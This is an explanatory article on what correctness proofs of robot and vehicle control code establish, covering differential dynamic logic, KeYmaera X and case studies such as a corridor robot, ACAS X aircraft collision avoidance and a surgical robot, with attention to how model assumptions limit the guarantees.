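# What a correctness proof of robot control code leaves unverified

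## What does a correctness proof of robot control code prove?

A robot's control program reads sensor values and chooses commands for the motors, brakes or steering. Control engineers call the physical part of the system the plant, which consists of the robot's body, its actuators and its surroundings. Most developers gain confidence in a control program by running it, in a simulator or on the robot, and watching for failures. A correctness proof is a mathematical argument that the program has a stated property in every case the argument covers. Software called a theorem prover checks each step.

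A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so the robot can be in infinitely many states. One bad run is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that no finite set of tests can show that all the states are safe. A proof can cover all of them at once, but they are the states of a mathematical model, so the result depends heavily on what the people doing the proof include in that model. Some proofs cover only the code, while others also cover the motion it causes.

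### Proofs about the code

In *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (2012), Täubig, Frese and colleagues verified a C program that was developed for driverless industrial vehicles in the German SAMS project. The program takes the vehicle's measured speed and turning rate, each as an interval wide enough to cover measurement error. It uses these intervals to compute a safety zone, an area of floor that contains everything the vehicle could touch while braking to a standstill. If a laser scanner finds an obstacle inside the zone, the vehicle brakes.

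To verify such a program, one writes a contract for each C function, with a precondition that must hold when the function is called and a postcondition that must hold when it returns. The team then used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that each function meets its contract. The most important postcondition is that, for a given braking distance and turning angle, the computed zone contains the path that every point of the vehicle sweeps out while braking. The proofs also rule out programming faults such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. A German certification authority, TÜV Süd Rail, accepted the software for uses up to SIL 3, the highest level that the standard IEC 61508 normally requires for safety at work.

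The guarantee depends on the given braking distance, which is calculated from measurements. Someone drives the vehicle straight ahead at one or more speeds, including its maximum, and records how far it travels after the brakes engage. A formula then interpolates between the measurements and extends them to curves. Whether the formula ever understates the true braking distance depends on physical assumptions, for instance that the vehicle keeps the same curvature while it brakes, and that the energy its brakes dissipate per second grows no faster than the square of its speed. Täubig and colleagues derived the formula from these assumptions with pen and paper, but used Isabelle to prove that the C code computes it.

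If the formula had been wrong and had given half the true distance, the proof that the code computes it would still have succeeded, and the vehicle would have hit obstacles. This is a limit of code-level proofs and no criticism of the project, which documented the derivation and had the certification authority review it. The proof also did not cover all of the code. The team formally verified 29 of the 39 C functions and relied on tests for the main function that ties the steps together.

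### Proofs about the code and the motion together

A proof that covers the robot's motion needs a single model of the control program and the plant. The program runs in a repeating cycle, in which it reads the sensors, computes a command, sends it, and waits for the next cycle. The robot moves continuously, and differential equations describe how its position and speed change over time. A model that combines discrete program steps with continuous motion is called a hybrid system.

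In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) built such a model of the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known obstacle avoidance method from the 1990s. The algorithm considers the combinations of forward speed and turning rate that the robot can reach within a short time. It discards those from which the robot could not stop before the nearest obstacle, then chooses the remaining one that makes the best progress towards the goal. Mitsch and colleagues left out this final choice and proved the stronger claim that every remaining combination is safe. Their model has equations for the robot's position, heading and speed, and the simplest of their theorems is that the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. The central condition in the proof, which holds throughout, is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/(2b),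 the distance the robot needs to stop from speed v when it brakes with deceleration b.

In Mitsch and colleagues' proof, the stopping distance is part of the theorem, whereas the SAMS team had to argue for it on paper. But Mitsch and colleagues' model contains no C code, so a sign error in an implementation of the algorithm would not contradict anything they proved.

Mitsch and colleagues present the two results as complementary, together forming a safety argument that runs from the concept (their model) to the implementation (the C program). That seems broadly right, but the two results match less closely than this suggests. Mitsch and colleagues describe the SAMS program as an implementation of the dynamic window algorithm, whereas Täubig and colleagues discuss that algorithm as related work and stress that their program only stops the vehicle and never steers it around obstacles. The two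 projects also model braking differently, one with measured distances and the other with a constant b. No theorem connects the C code to the hybrid system, so anyone who treats the two proofs as a single argument has to judge that they describe the same behaviour.

### How to read a statement about a hybrid system

Mitsch and colleagues stated their theorems in differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer developed for proving properties of all runs of a hybrid system. KeYmaera, the predecessor of the dL theorem prover KeYmaera X, checked their obstacle-avoidance proofs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer 2019) describes other proofs, which cover trains and an airborne collision avoidance system.

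dL represents a hybrid system as a hybrid program, whose notation looks like a small programming language with differential equations added.

| Notation | Read aloud | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | "x becomes e" | Gives x the value of e |
| x := * | "x becomes anything" | Gives x an arbitrary real value |
| ?Q | "test Q" | Carries on if Q is true; if Q is false, the run does not count |
| α ; β | "α, then β" | Runs α and afterwards β |
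| α ∪ β | "α or β" | Runs either one, with no rule about which |
| α* | "repeat α" | Runs α any number of times, including zero |
| {x' = f(x) & Q} | "x changes at rate f(x) while Q" | Lets time pass, for as long or short as one likes, provided Q stays true |
| [α]P | "after every run of α, P" | True if P holds wherever α can end |

The typical safety theorem has the form

φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ

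Read from left to right, the formula means that if φ (phi, the initial condition) holds, then (the arrow) after every run (the square brackets) of the control program followed by (the semicolon) the plant, repeated any number of times (the star), ψ (psi, the postcondition) holds. A C function's contract also has a precondition and a postcondition, but here time passes and things move between the two.

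If ψ holds after every run, it holds throughout the motion. The plant can stop at any moment, and the loop can end after any number of rounds, so every instant of the motion is the end of some run.

The star, the ∪ and the assignment x := * also leave some choices unspecified on purpose. A real control program picks one speed for comfort, battery life or progress. The model can allow any speed within limits, so a single proof covers every control program that respects those limits. These symbols can also represent unknowns, such as what another vehicle will do next.

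### A robot in a corridor

The smallest useful example comes from *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), which describes a chain of tools for turning verified models into machine code. A robot drives straight down a corridor towards an obstacle. The variable d is its distance from the obstacle, v is its speed, and t is a clock that restarts at every decision. The constants V and ε (epsilon) have no fixed value in the model. V is the robot's top speed, and ε is the control cycle bound, the longest time the model allows between two decisions of the control program. The sign ∧ means "and".

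```
φ      is   d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0
ctrl   is   (drive ∪ stop); t := 0
drive  is   ?d ≥ εV; v := *; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V
stop   is   v := 0
plant  is   {d' = −v, t' = 1 & t ≤ ε}
ψ      is   d ≥ 0
```

At each decision the robot may drive only if d ≥ εV, which means it has enough room to go at top speed for a whole cycle. It may then take any speed from 0 to V. Stopping needs no test, so the robot can always stop. After the decision, the distance shrinks at rate v (d' = −v) while the clock runs, and the part after the & ensures that the control program runs again by the time the clock reaches ε. The claim is that d never becomes negative, meaning the robot never drives through the obstacle.

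Bohrer and colleagues tested this on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. Its control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for the distance sensor. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the threshold εV is 5.5 cm. If the robot is 6 cm from an obstacle when it makes a decision, it may drive, because it will travel at most 5.5 cm before its next decision. In that worst case, it has 0.5 cm left and must stop. At 5 cm it must stop immediately. Moving at 1 cm/s would still be safe for one cycle, but the model is slightly more cautious than necessary because its test uses the top speed V instead of the speed the robot is about to choose.

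### The proof

The loop can repeat any number of times, so checking one round after another would never end. The way out is induction, with the help of an invariant: a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. For a candidate J there are three things to prove:

- φ → J: the initial condition guarantees J.
- J → [ctrl; plant] J: if J holds before a cycle, it holds after it.
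- J → ψ: J guarantees the postcondition.

For the corridor robot, J can be d ≥ 0 itself, together with V ≥ 0 and ε ≥ 0. No statement in the program can change the last two conditions. The top and bottom lines of the list then follow immediately, and only the middle line takes work to prove.

Assume d ≥ 0 at the start of a cycle. The control program either stops the robot or drives it. The model does not determine which, so the proof has to handle both. If the robot stops, v is 0, the distance does not change, and d ≥ 0 still holds at the end of the cycle.

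If the robot drives, it has passed the test, so d ≥ εV when it decides, and it has picked a speed v ≤ V. After a time t ≤ ε, it has covered the distance vt, which is at most εV and therefore no more than the initial value of d. So d is still at least 0, which completes the proof.

This argument used the solution of the differential equation, "distance covered equals speed times time". Most equations of motion have no solution as simple as that, so KeYmaera X can also work from the equation directly. Bohrer and colleagues use the condition

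d ≥ v(ε − t)

which means that the room left is at least what the robot needs for the rest of the cycle. It holds right after the decision, when t is 0: a driving robot has d ≥ εV ≥ εv, and for a stopped robot the right-hand side is 0. From then on the left side changes at rate −v, and so does the right side, because ε − t shrinks by one second per second. Two quantities that change at the same rate keep their order, so the condition survives for as long as the plant runs. And since t never exceeds ε and v is never negative, v(ε − t) is never below 0, which gives d ≥ 0 again. In the curved motion that Mitsch and colleagues studied the algebra is much longer, but the method is the same.

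### Where the assumptions sit

If one cycle of the GoPiGo3 takes 0.30 seconds instead of 0.22, the robot can decide to drive at full speed from 6 cm away, cover up to 7.5 cm before its next decision, and hit the obstacle. This collision does not refute the theorem. The constraint t ≤ ε excludes late decisions from the model, so "after every run" does not include this run.

Each part of the formula contains an assumption of this kind.

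| Part of the formula | In the corridor model | What has to be true of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | d ≥ 0 | The robot starts on the near side of the obstacle |
| Symbolic constants | V, ε | The numbers put in for them (25 cm/s, 0.22 s) are real upper limits |
| Control program | ctrl | The running code only does what ctrl permits, and rounding never turns a failed test into a passed one |
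| Differential equation | d' = −v | The gap closes at the chosen speed, v := 0 stops the robot at once, and the obstacle does not approach |
| Domain constraint | t ≤ ε | The next decision never comes late |
| The variable d | d in the test and d in the equation | The number the control program reads is the true distance |
| Postcondition | d ≥ 0 | Staying on the near side of the obstacle is what people want from the robot |

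The row about the variable d is the easiest to overlook because the formula uses the same letter for two different things. In the test ?d ≥ εV, d is a number in the computer's memory, while in the equation d' = −v it is the actual distance along the corridor floor. Using one letter for both assumes a perfect sensor. The laser sensor on the GoPiGo3 can be off by up to 3 cm, which is more than half of the 5.5 cm threshold.

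The differential equation is not exactly true of this robot either. In the model the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed. Bohrer and colleagues handled this outside the proof by accounting for the 2.5 cm in the sensed distance, so that d stands for the room left after stopping. This is a sensible fix, but KeYmaera X cannot check it because it is a decision about what a symbol stands for.

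As for the postcondition, d ≥ 0 counts a robot that just touches the obstacle as safe, and also a robot that never moves.

### True of the model

The theorem remains true whatever happens in any corridor, because it is about the model, but it does not establish that the model fits the robot. Platzer illustrates this with a standard KeYmaera X exercise, a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it fell. If the file bouncing-ball.kyx is renamed car.kyx, the proof still succeeds, but it shows nothing about the safety of cars. The model is inaccurate even for balls, since the proved version assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do stay below their starting height, but this theorem does not show that. Platzer distinguishes whether the model was built right, which a proof can settle, from whether it is the right model, which the proof leaves open.

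Formal verification can show that a model has no bugs but not whether the model is realistic, write Mitsch and colleagues. They add that any model "necessarily deviates from the real system at least to some extent". Part of their answer is to have the robot compare its measurements with the model as it drives.

A theorem of this kind can apply to a real machine even though every model deviates from it. The theorem covers all runs of the model, so the real robot has to stay among those runs, or at least within what the proof uses, which can be less than the equations state. The corridor proof uses the equation d' = −v only to show that d does not fall faster than v(ε − t). A robot that rolls a little slower than its commanded speed violates the equation but satisfies this bound, so the argument for d ≥ 0 still works. If the robot rolls faster than commanded, or keeps rolling after v := 0 by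 more than the margin in d allows, the argument fails at that step.

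## What have KeYmaera X proofs established for real robots and vehicles?

The corridor proof fits on half a page, but a proof about a robot that steers, or about two aircraft, can have thousands of steps. Researchers have used KeYmaera X and its predecessors on ground robots, an aircraft collision avoidance system, a surgical robot and trains. The results vary considerably in how closely they match real machines.

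### How the prover works

KeYmaera X proves a formula by breaking its hybrid program into smaller parts. By one of its axioms, [α ∪ β]P is equivalent to [α]P ∧ [β]P, meaning that P holds after every run of "α or β" exactly when it holds after every run of α and every run of β. The corridor proof used this axiom to handle stopping and driving separately. Similar axioms remove sequences, tests and assignments until only statements about real numbers remain, such as "if 0 ≤ v ≤ V, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and d ≥ εV, then d − vt ≥ 0".

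An algorithm can decide whether any statement of this kind is true. KeYmaera X sends these statements to Mathematica or to Z3, a solver for logical formulas. But the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of times a statement alternates between "for all" and "there exists". A statement can therefore take too long to decide until a person simplifies it.

Platzer estimates that the soundness of KeYmaera X's proofs depends on under 2,000 lines of its own code, which contain the axioms and the mechanism that applies them. An error in the proof search or user interface can prevent a proof but cannot get a false one accepted. However, KeYmaera X normally trusts the answers of its arithmetic solvers, so an error in a solver could get a false proof accepted.

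Users often have to supply the invariants. KeYmaera X can generate some, and dL can always prove or disprove that a proposed arithmetic formula is an invariant of a differential equation. Finding a suitable invariant is usually harder than checking it, and requires understanding why the system is safe.

Reachability tools such as SpaceEx and Flow* don't require the user to supply an invariant, but they accept fewer problems. They start from a set of initial states and compute, step by step, a larger set that contains every state the system can reach from there. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Mitsch and colleagues point out that SpaceEx focuses on piecewise linear systems. The equations for a robot on a curved path fall outside this class because they multiply variables together. Flow* accepts nonlinear equations but follows the system only for a bounded time.

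Reachability tools also typically work with specific numbers, while a dL proof can leave them as symbols. For the corridor robot, a reachability tool could show that the robot is safe for the first minute with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a cycle of 0.22 seconds. The dL proof covers every top speed and cycle length, with no time limit.

### Ground robots

Mitsch and colleagues' proofs about the dynamic window algorithm use symbols rather than fixed numbers for the robot's maximum acceleration A, its braking deceleration b, its maximum turning rate Ω, the control cycle bound ε and the maximum speed V of any obstacle. Someone who fits the robot with better brakes, which change b, or a faster computer, which reduces ε, therefore needs no new proof.

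At each decision, the modelled robot can brake along its current curve, remain stationary if it has already stopped, or pick a new curve and accelerate. It can take the last option only if the obstacle is farther away than the distance it needs to react and stop. The original algorithm assumes that a robot can change its speed instantly, but in Mitsch and colleagues' model the robot controls only its acceleration, which is closer to how motors and brakes work.

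A real room contains many obstacles, and the algorithm has to find the nearest one. The model omits this search. Whenever the robot considers a new curve, the assignment x := * sets the obstacle's position to an arbitrary point, and the robot tests its distance from that point. Since the theorem holds for every choice of point, it holds for the nearest obstacle too. This keeps the model small, and the same proof applies to any number of obstacles.

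The easiest theorem to prove is that the robot never touches a stationary obstacle, because only the robot moves. If obstacles can move, no robot can rule out every collision, since one may run into it while it stands still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved several versions of the theorem that divide responsibility for avoiding collisions differently. One version also requires the robot to leave obstacles enough room to brake. This is harder to prove because the proof must show that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time.

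Further proofs show that the robot can still avoid collisions when there are bounded errors in its measured position and speed and bounded disturbances of its actuators. Other proofs show that a robot following the collision-avoidance rules can also reach its waypoints and get through intersections, which the safety theorems alone do not establish.

The assumptions are fairly mild for proofs of this kind. The robot drives forwards along arcs, as robots with many common wheel arrangements can. It brakes at a deceleration of at least b and makes a new control decision within time ε, and no obstacle moves faster than V. The model represents the robot as a point, so a developer has to enlarge the obstacles to account for the robot's real shape.

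These theorems give developers a condition to build into a control program, or to check while another planning method makes the decisions. None of them is about a particular robot's software.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The work on ACAS X started from a system that other people had designed without verification in mind. Large passenger aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing ACAS X as its successor. Both systems give only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend". They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

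ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. Its designers modelled how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and an optimizer computed scores that make near collisions rare without disturbing pilots too often. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied a development version, run 13, in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). Run 13's table combines two smaller ones with about 700,000 and 38 million points, which gives 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice.

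Nobody could write an invariant for that table by hand. No advice can prevent a near collision if two aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre, so a theorem that the table always prevents one would be false. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out a safe region for each possible advisory, which is the set of situations in which following the advisory prevents a near collision. They proved these regions correct and then looked up what the table advises in each situation.

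#### How to find a safe region

Suppose the system tells the pilot to climb at rate u or faster, and the aircraft currently climbs at a lower rate v. All speeds here are relative to the other aircraft, which the literature calls the intruder. A pilot who obeys immediately but does the bare minimum accelerates upwards at a fixed rate a until the aircraft climbs at u, then holds that rate. After time t the aircraft has gained the height

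h(t) = vt + at²/2 while t ≤ (u − v)/a

h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards

A pilot who responds more strongly ends up higher, so every obedient pilot's aircraft stays on or above this path. Now let the intruder start at horizontal distance r and height y relative to the aircraft, with the gap closing at speed s. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t ≥ 0,

|r − st| > 500 or y < h(t) − 100

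with distances in feet. The first part means that the two are far enough apart horizontally, and the second that the intruder is far enough below. An intruder above the path gets no such guarantee, because nothing in the advice limits how hard the pilot may climb.

This condition is convenient for the proof, but because it must hold at every time t, it is useless for checking billions of table entries. Jeannin and colleagues worked out the region's boundary by hand, as a sequence of parabolas and straight lines, and proved in KeYmaera that this description is equivalent to the original condition. The main theorem is that if every advisory satisfies the condition when the system issues it, no near collision occurs in the model, however often the advice changes.

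The theorem and the comparison depend on these assumptions:

- The system knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and its rate of climb or descent does not change.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot begins to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For advice that strengthens an earlier advisory, the limits are 3 seconds and g/3.

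Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by noting that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is true of ordinary flight, but the assumption is less reliable in an emergency. If the intruder also carries a collision avoidance system, its pilot receives advice and starts to manoeuvre just when the theorem assumes straight flight.

#### What the comparison found

In one of the situations checked, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they pass each other after about 22 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descends at 50 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If nobody intervenes, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds and later pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

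The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys with a vertical acceleration of g/4 levels off after gaining about 155 feet. By the time the aircraft pass, the intruder has descended to about 89 feet, less than 70 feet below the pilot's aircraft. Unless the system corrects it in time, the advice turns a safe encounter into a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem largely to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving those estimates.

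With a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds, 2.3% of the 648.6 billion table entries were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advisory fell outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe. The other 97.7% include situations in which no available advisory passes the test. These do not count as counterexamples, because the table had no safe alternative, but the aircraft may still collide.

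A longer article, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counts these situations separately. For this test, it considers only the roughly 196 billion entries in which the system had previously detected no conflict. With a 3-second delay, during which the pilot may accelerate at up to g/3, about 15 billion entries were counterexamples and 11.6 billion had no safe advisory. By subtraction, around 86% passed.

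Most of the counterexamples did not worry the developers, because ACAS X is designed to give limited advice at first and strengthen it if the danger grows, whereas the test treated every advisory as final. The 2016 article therefore calls an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or later advice can still make it safe. Under this criterion, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining counterexamples are more serious because later advice can no longer make the advisory safe, and the model offers a better choice.

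In one such case, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet horizontally, and the table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The pilot's aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the strongest descent advisory is for only 2,500, so a later advisory to descend faster cannot open a large enough gap. By then it is also too late to climb. An immediate "do not descend" advisory would have left the pilot a way to keep the aircraft far enough apart.

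Even a safeable counterexample does not prove that two aircraft would collide. The conditions are sufficient for safety, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, and the assumed pilot may behave worse than a real one. The developers used the counterexamples to stress-test the complete system, which resolved many of the original ones with later advice. Their simulations had independently found a "do not climb" problem very similar to the one above. The comparison was therefore one of several ways to find such errors, though it covered far more situations than a simulation could.

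The comparison checked only the corners of the table's cells. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries, so an advisory can come out best in the middle of a cell without being best at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. The proof therefore covers the safe regions but not the table, which has only been tested against them.

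The test took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. Preparing the proofs took people longer than checking them took computers, mainly because some of the arithmetic involved 18 variables and had to be simplified by hand.

#### An intruder that manoeuvres

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It models the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, using differential game logic, an extension of dL. A safety theorem in this logic states that the pilot has a winning strategy, a way to avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits.

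Let c be the intruder's greatest vertical acceleration, and a the least acceleration the advisory requires. The winning strategy is to accelerate in the advised direction at a + c until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at c, the aircraft's acceleration relative to it is at least a, which is all that the earlier safe regions require. The pilot has to know c, but not what the intruder is doing. The theorem doesn't cover an intruder whose c is so large that the aircraft cannot accelerate at a + c.

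In the game, where the intruder can maneuver, the theorem guarantees only that the pilot has some safe way to follow the advisory, whereas the earlier theorems guaranteed that every way of following it was safe, including doing the bare minimum. If the advisory requires g/4 and the intruder can accelerate at up to g/8, the strategy calls for 3g/8, and a pilot who pulls only g/4 is not guaranteed to be safe.

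Cleaveland and colleagues proved this for vertical manoeuvres with and without follow-up advice. If the intruder changes its horizontal motion, their proof covers only a single advisory that the pilot follows indefinitely. Proofs with follow-up advice took much more effort. The simplest of the seven proofs has 163 steps in KeYmaera X's proof language and takes 18 seconds to check, while the longest has 3,402 steps and takes half an hour.

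### A surgical robot

Engineers at Johns Hopkins University built an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot arm hold the same tool. Before the operation, the surgeon defines flat boundaries around the area where the tool may go. The robot senses how hard the surgeon pushes and turns that force into motion, but slows the tool within a distance D of a boundary.

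An early version, which the engineers tested on a cadaver, slowed all motion near a boundary, even when the surgeon was pulling the tool away from it. The designers wanted to slow only the part of the motion directed at the boundary. For a tool with velocity p′ at distance d from the boundary, their new rule produces the velocity

p′ − (1 − d/D)(p′ · n)n

where n is a vector of length 1 that points away from the boundary into the permitted area. The product p′ · n is the speed in that direction. At distance D the rule changes nothing, and at the boundary it removes the whole perpendicular part, so that the tool can only slide along the surface.

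In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) tried to prove that a robot's tool never crosses a boundary. They succeeded for an idealized robot with one boundary and an instant response. The real control program could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and in that time a tool moving at 10 cm/s travels 1.8 mm. If the zone where the program slows the tool is narrower than that, the tool can pass through it and cross the boundary between two decisions. Kouskoulas and colleagues changed the program to calculate where the tool could go before the next decision and slow the tool beforehand if necessary.

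This worked for one boundary, but the proof failed for several. The program corrected the velocity for each boundary in turn, so a later correction could undo an earlier one. Suppose two boundaries meet at an angle of 60° and the tool slides along the first into the corner. The first correction changes nothing, because the tool is moving parallel to the first boundary. The second correction removes the motion toward the second boundary, and the remaining motion, along the second boundary, takes the tool through the first. With the formula above, the tool crosses the first boundary at 43% of its original speed.

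The designers had noticed irregular behavior at acute angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice. The failed proof showed that it did, and that the fault occurs when boundaries partly face each other. A simulation could also have exposed the fault if someone had thought to place two boundaries at an acute angle and push the tool into the corner.

The repaired program again multiplies the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1, which shortens the tool's path without changing its direction. If the full path stays on the permitted side of a flat boundary, the shortened path does too, so a correction for one boundary can no longer make the tool cross another. The program applies the factor only when the tool is heading for a boundary, so the surgeon can still pull it away freely.

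The repair changes how the robot feels in the surgeon's hand. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013), a tutorial on a simpler version, describes boundaries under the subtractive rule as slippery, because the tool slides along them. Under multiplication, the boundaries feel sticky. Surgeons would have to judge whether they can work well with sticky boundaries, since the theorem doesn't address this.

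The final theorem covers any number of flat boundaries, at any position and angle in three dimensions. A proof for three boundaries would have been easier, but it would not have covered a surgeon who defined a fourth. The proof required a version of dL that can refer to arbitrarily many objects, and a related prover called KeYmaeraD. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, which a laptop checked in 70 minutes. The tutorial's proof for a single boundary in two dimensions has 1,582 steps.

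The model simplifies the robot. It treats the factor that converts force into speed as a constant, but the real robot varies it so that the surgeon can switch between fast and delicate movements. It also assumes that the force changes at a steady rate within each cycle and that the electronics carry out the commanded motion perfectly. Kouskoulas and colleagues found faults in a control program designed for a real robot, but they report no trial of the repaired program on that robot.

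### Trains and a robot that ran verified code

Platzer also lists railway systems among the applications of KeYmaera X, and these proofs are also about models. Like the corridor robot, a train moves along a line and has to stop before a given point, such as the end of the stretch of track it has permission to enter.

No verified program drove a physical machine in any of the cases above. One did in the GoPiGo3 experiment by Bohrer and colleagues, but the problem was much simpler.

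| What people checked | Case | What the theorem guarantees | Connection to a real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model only | Ground robots | The robot does not cause a collision, for all values of the symbolic limits | Developers can build the proved conditions into their own robots |
| A model only | ACAS X with a manoeuvring intruder | The pilot always has a way to avoid a near collision | The advisories are those of ACAS X |
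| A model only | Surgical robot | The tool never crosses any of the flat boundaries | The faulty design was for an existing robot, with no reported trial of the repair |
| A model only | Trains | Safety of a railway model | Someone has to show that the train fits the model |
| A model compared with an industrial product under development | ACAS X, run 13 | Advice inside the safe regions prevents near collisions with a straight-flying intruder | Comparison with 648.6 billion table entries, which led to design changes |
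| Code running on hardware | GoPiGo3 in a corridor | The robot never drives through the obstacle | Generated machine code ran on the robot |

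## What if the robot does not move as the equations say?

A safety proof for a robot needs equations of motion. People omit many details from these equations so that a theorem prover can process them. How much an omission matters depends on how the proof uses the equation. A robot can drift off its modelled curve without harm, but if its brakes are weaker than modelled, it can hit an obstacle at most of its original speed.

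### Why the proofs simplify the motion

Mitsch and colleagues model the ground robot as a point that drives along arcs. They assume that its wheels never slip, so its speed always equals the radius of the curve times the turning rate. They also assume that a new command changes the acceleration immediately and that the acceleration then stays constant until the next decision. In their model, full braking always slows the robot at the rate b, regardless of the floor, the load or the state of the battery.

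The main reason for these choices is that the algorithm that settles the last steps of a KeYmaera X proof can handle only basic arithmetic and comparisons. The usual equations for a curve contain the sine and cosine of the robot's heading, which no algorithm can handle in general. Mitsch and colleagues replaced the sine and cosine with two variables, dx and dy, which give the robot's direction and follow the equations dx' = −ω·dy and dy' = ω·dx, where ω (omega) is the turning rate. The new equations describe exactly the same motion.

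The other simplifications make the model less accurate, but they reduce the number of variables. A robot modeled as a point has no corners to track. With constant acceleration, the distance covered within a cycle is a simple quadratic function of time, whereas a brake whose force builds up gradually would need at least one more variable and one more equation. The model includes the minimum braking rate b for a different reason, which is that no distance would be safe if the brakes could be arbitrarily weak.

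Kouskoulas and colleagues' tutorial on the surgical robot shows how a single refinement to the model can complicate the control program. Their first model keeps the surgeon's force constant within each step, so the tool moves at a constant speed. In a more realistic model, the force changes at a steady rate, and the tool follows a parabola that may bend towards the boundary or away from it. The control program then has to handle the different kinds of path separately.

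As in the corridor, the proof for ground robots doesn't rely on everything its equations state. For stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues draw a square around the robot's position at its last decision. They show that the robot stays inside the square because it cannot move farther along either axis than the distance it drives. This holds for any path of that length, so a robot that skids wide of its arc is still safe if it doesn't travel farther in total. However, the square makes the robot more cautious than necessary, requiring an obstacle that lies diagonally from it to be up to 41% farther away than it needs to be.

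Mitsch and colleagues also proved a less cautious rule for sharp turns. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle with a radius of 32 cm never gets more than 64 cm from where it started, so the new rule measures how far the obstacle is from the circle. A stationary obstacle can be any distance from the circle, however small, as long as it isn't on it. A robot that skids a centimetre off the circle can then hit an obstacle that the rule allowed it to pass. The second rule lets the robot through tighter spaces, but its proof assumes that the wheels don't skid.

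### The stopping distance

Suppose the robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the control program decides to accelerate. In the worst case the robot accelerates at its maximum rate A for a whole control cycle ε before the program can change its mind. In that time it covers

vε + Aε²/2

and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking at rate b from that speed takes a further

(v + Aε)²/(2b)

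If one multiplies out the square, adds the two distances and collects terms, the total is

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The modelled robot may accelerate only if the obstacle is farther away than this. The first term is the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. The second is the distance added by reacting up to one cycle late, which includes the distance covered in that cycle and the extra braking distance for the speed gained.

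A robot moving at 1 m/s with A = b = 1 m/s² and a cycle of 0.05 seconds speeds up to 1.05 m/s over the first 5.125 cm, then needs another 55.125 cm to stop, for a total of 0.6025 m. Mitsch and colleagues list 0.61 m, apparently rounded up, which is safe because it leaves slightly more room than the robot needs.

The original dynamic window algorithm used only the first term, which is 0.5 m here. A robot using it could start 0.5 m from an obstacle, keep moving at 1 m/s for one more cycle, then brake as hard as the model allows, and still hit the obstacle at about 0.32 m/s. Researchers found the missing term when they tried to prove the algorithm safe.

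### Weak brakes and late brakes

Suppose the same robot decides to accelerate from just over 0.6025 m away, but its brakes slow it at only 0.5 m/s² instead of 1. Worn brakes, a wet floor or a heavy load could cause this. A 5% downhill slope would have nearly the same effect, because gravity would cancel 0.49 m/s² of braking.

The robot starts to brake at 1.05 m/s with about 55 cm to go. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by twice the deceleration times the distance, so at the obstacle it is

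1.05² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.55125 ≈ 0.551

and the robot hits at about 0.74 m/s. Brakes at half strength remove only half of the kinetic energy over the same distance. To stop in time, the robot would have needed about 1.15 m.

Full-strength brakes can also fail to prevent a collision if they act late. If they take 0.2 seconds to engage and the robot rolls on at 1.05 m/s in the meantime, it travels 21 cm before it begins to slow down. It then has about 34 cm left and hits the obstacle at about 0.65 m/s. It would have needed 81 cm to stop in time. If the motor keeps accelerating the robot until the brakes engage, the impact speed rises to about 0.96 m/s.

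As with the late decision in the corridor, neither collision refutes the theorem. The theorem covers only runs of the model, and no run includes a robot that is told to brake and then slows at half the rate b or keeps rolling for 0.2 seconds before it slows.

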